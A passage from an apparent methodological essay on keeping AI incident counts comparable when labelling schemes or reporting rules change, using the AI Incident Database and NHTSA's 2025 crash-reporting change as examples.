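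The correction's accuracy depends on how accurately the ratio is known. With 6 of 15 incidents in education, the true ratio could plausibly be from 0.20 to 0.64, so the converted count for the first year could be anything from 6 to 19. The second year's 18 incidents could then be a tripling or a slight fall. Coders would have to label about 90 incidents of that type under both schemes to estimate a ratio of this size to within 0.1. AIID has roughly 70 incidents per category if they are divided among 24 subdomains, so only broad categories would give usable ratios.

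Relabelling everything may be better for a database of this size. A language model can process 1,700 incidents quickly, and AIID already publishes snapshots of its past contents. The Tracker's team could rerun each new version of its pipeline on the whole database, keep the old labels with a version number, and publish both sets of counts by type. People would need to check a sample from each version, because a pipeline that gets better at recognising one failure type will also change that type's ratio.

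Ratios also go out of date. If most education incidents used to involve exam-monitoring software and now involve deepfakes of pupils, a ratio from the older cases may be wrong for the newer ones. AI incident records are also far fewer than the death certificates statisticians can rely on, and they come from articles that vary greatly in detail rather than from a standard form.

Coding records twice cannot recover reports that nobody filed. Since June 2025, NHTSA's order has not required companies to report most minor rear-end bumps, so researchers can't convert the new counts into the old ones. They can try to remove from the older reports every crash that the new rule would exclude, if the descriptions allow them to judge whether the damage exceeded $1,000. It would have been more reliable to have a few large companies report under both rules for six months, so that NHTSA could publish the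 ratio between the two counts for each crash type. Regulators could require this the next time they change a reporting threshold for crashes or any other AI incident.
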